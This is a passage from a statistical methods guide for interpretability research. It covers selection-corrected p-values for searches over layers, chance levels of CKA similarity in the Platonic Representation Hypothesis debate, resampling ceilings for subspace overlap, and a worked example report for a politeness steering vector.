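A Bonferroni correction is often too strict for a search over layers, because neighbouring layers give similar results, so 32 layers don't amount to 32 independent tests. A better method is to repeat the whole search for each random draw and compare the original best score with the best scores from the random draws.

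```
searched_p_value(tested, B):
    observed = best score of tested over all layers and strengths
    b = 0
    repeat B times:
        v = one draw from the baseline
        best = best score of v over the same layers and strengths
        if best >= observed: b = b + 1
    return (b + 1) / (B + 1)
```

For a search through an SAE's directions, one draw is a whole random dictionary.

For a label-shuffled baseline, each draw should use the same shuffle at every layer. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) did this when searching 32 layers of a language model for the one that most influenced how the model used demographic identity. Each draw flipped the sign of a test item's result at all layers together, which kept neighbouring layers as similar as they were in the real data. Shuffling each layer separately would give each draw more independent chances of a high score and make the test too strict.

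Some searches are easy to overlook. In the same study, layer 1 first stood out as a candidate in the initial results, which included one of the four types of comparison. The study therefore reports that the p-value of 0.016 for that type at layer 1 is subject to selection. Layer 1 had already been chosen when the other three types were added.

Choosing the settings on one part of the data and reporting the score on another also reduces selection bias. This sometimes makes little difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) first chose the best layer on the same data it used for the scores, then repeated the choice on separate data. The scores at the layers used in the paper were still within 0.006 of the best layer's, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

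Even with separate data, the random directions need the same search, because their best layers can have an advantage on new data too.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) shows how much the choice of settings can matter. It tested whether a language model could locate a vector injected into its activations. At one fixed setting, a probe found the right location 83.1% of the time, but the model's answers were right only 37.7% of the time. With the injection layer and strength chosen to suit the model's answers, those answers were right 89.6% of the time. Someone who saw only the results at the fixed setting might have concluded that the model was generally bad at this task.

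### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rose with the language model's capability. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that much of this rise occurred because the scores expected by chance increase with model size (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

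One of the scores was linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). To calculate it, researchers run n matched inputs, such as images and their captions, through the two models. The rows of X and Y are the two models' activations, after subtracting each model's mean. The score is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Dividing the entries of XᵀY by n − 1 gives the sample covariances between the dimensions of one model and those of the other. Even if the models are unrelated, these covariances are not exactly zero in a finite sample. When every dimension is independent with variance 1, each squared covariance averages 1/(n − 1). There are d_x·d_y of them, so their expected sum is d_x·d_y/(n − 1).

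For two Gaussian models of equal width d, dividing by the expected size of the denominator gives a chance CKA of about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.33 for a width of 512 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096, so two unrelated wide models can look much more similar than two unrelated narrow ones. When the variance is uneven, the effective dimension replaces d in this formula, which lowers the chance value. But when Gröger and colleagues compared real vision models on the same 1,024 images, the threshold for exceeding chance still rose with the models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

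Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which also favours deeper models because they have more pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 80-layer models have 6,400. If the scores were independent and normal, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for 144 pairs and 3.7 for 6,400. Similarity between neighbouring layers reduces this growth. In general, Gröger and colleagues prove that for M pairs, the expected excess over the mean grows no faster than √(log M).

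Their correction handles both effects by shuffling the inputs:

1. Calculate the similarity for every pair of layers and record the highest value, T.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each image is matched with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers.
3. Recalculate the similarity for every pair of layers and record the highest value.
4. Repeat the shuffling at least 200 times, and calculate the p-value as (b + 1)/(B + 1).
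5. Find the threshold τ that T has to exceed to be significant at the 5% level, and report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

For example, if T is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2. Shuffling leaves each model's activations unchanged, so it preserves their width and uneven variance. If some inputs are related, such as several photographs of one scene, the shuffle has to keep them together.

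Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score doesn't work. In simulations with unrelated models, scores corrected this way still rose with the number of layers.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. They also measured local similarity as the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common. The chance value of this score for n inputs is 10/(n − 1) whatever the width, or about 0.01 for 1,024 inputs. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

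| Similarity score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The trend in global similarity largely disappeared, while the trend in local similarity hardly changed. The version of CKA in the middle row already corrects for most of the width effect, which suggests that the search over layers was an important part of the problem. The correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is not negligible, but the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models, so the estimate is less certain than one from 204 independent points.

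All 204 pairs were significantly similar on both global and local scores, so the correction doesn't rule out global similarity between the models. Most pairs had a p-value of about 0.002, the smallest possible with 500 shuffles. The p-values therefore couldn't distinguish global from local similarity, and the conclusion is based on the size of the corrected scores. Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

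### An upper reference from resampling

Noisy estimates can lower the measured overlap between two subspaces of a language model, just as they can in neural recordings. The overlap between two estimates of the same subspace, each made from resampled data, gives a realistic ceiling, which may be far below 1.

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* built two-dimensional subspaces for five categories of requests that models often refuse, such as those for harmful or copyrighted content. It then resampled the training examples and rebuilt each subspace. The table gives the average overlaps at the eighth layer from the output, where the chance value is about 0.0005.

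| Model | Different categories | Same category, rebuilt from resampled data | First overlap as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.538 | 0.686 | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.306 | 0.402 | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.306 | 0.331 | 92% |

The study calls the subspaces highly reproducible because two estimates of the same subspace overlap at least several hundred times as much as random subspaces would. But an overlap of 0.331 means that most of the squared length of one estimate lies outside the other.

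The overlap between categories should be compared with the ceiling, which is how much a category's subspace overlaps with itself. In Mistral, the overlap between categories is 0.306 and the ceiling is only slightly higher, so the low overlap is little evidence that the categories use different dimensions. Gemma has the same overlap between categories but a higher ceiling, which leaves more room for a real difference.

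The ceiling is an estimate that depends on the resampling method. Comparing a resampled subspace with the original tends to overestimate the ceiling, because the two share data. Splitting the examples in half avoids the shared data but tends to underestimate the ceiling, because each half has fewer examples. Comparing two resampled subspaces with each other is a reasonable compromise. If the two subspaces in the main comparison have different ceilings, the report should give both.

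### A worked report

Suppose a researcher builds a contrastive vector from 200 pairs of prompts to make a model's replies more polite. The invented report below includes the information a reader needs to judge the result.

| Item | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Baseline families | Covariance-matched directions and label-shuffled directions |
| Draws | 999 from each family |
| Dose | Mean KL divergence of 0.1 on 256 neutral prompts, matched separately for every direction at every layer |
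| Search | Best of eight layers on 100 prompts, repeated for every random direction |
| Test | Share of polite replies on 400 new prompts, with one average per direction |
| Effect of the tested vector | From 31% to 52%, a gain of 21 percentage points (95% interval over prompts: 16 to 26) |
| Covariance-matched gains | Median 4 points, 95th percentile 11 |
| Label-shuffled gains | Median 6 points, 95th percentile 17 |
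| Rank | 1st of 1,000 against covariance-matched directions, 24th of 1,000 against label-shuffled ones |
| p-values, corrected for two tests | 0.002 and 0.024 |
| Alignment | Cosines of the label-shuffled directions with the tested vector have a standard deviation of 0.45 |
| Upper reference | Vectors rebuilt from resampled pairs gained 17 to 24 points |

These results support the following sentence: "At equal KL divergence on neutral prompts, and with the layer chosen the same way for every direction, the politeness vector increased the share of polite replies by 21 percentage points, more than all 999 covariance-matched directions and 976 of the 999 label-shuffled directions."

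Shortening this to "random directions had no effect" would be misleading, because the median label-shuffled direction gained 6 points. Reporting only the p-value of 0.002 would also be misleading, because it would leave out the stricter comparison.
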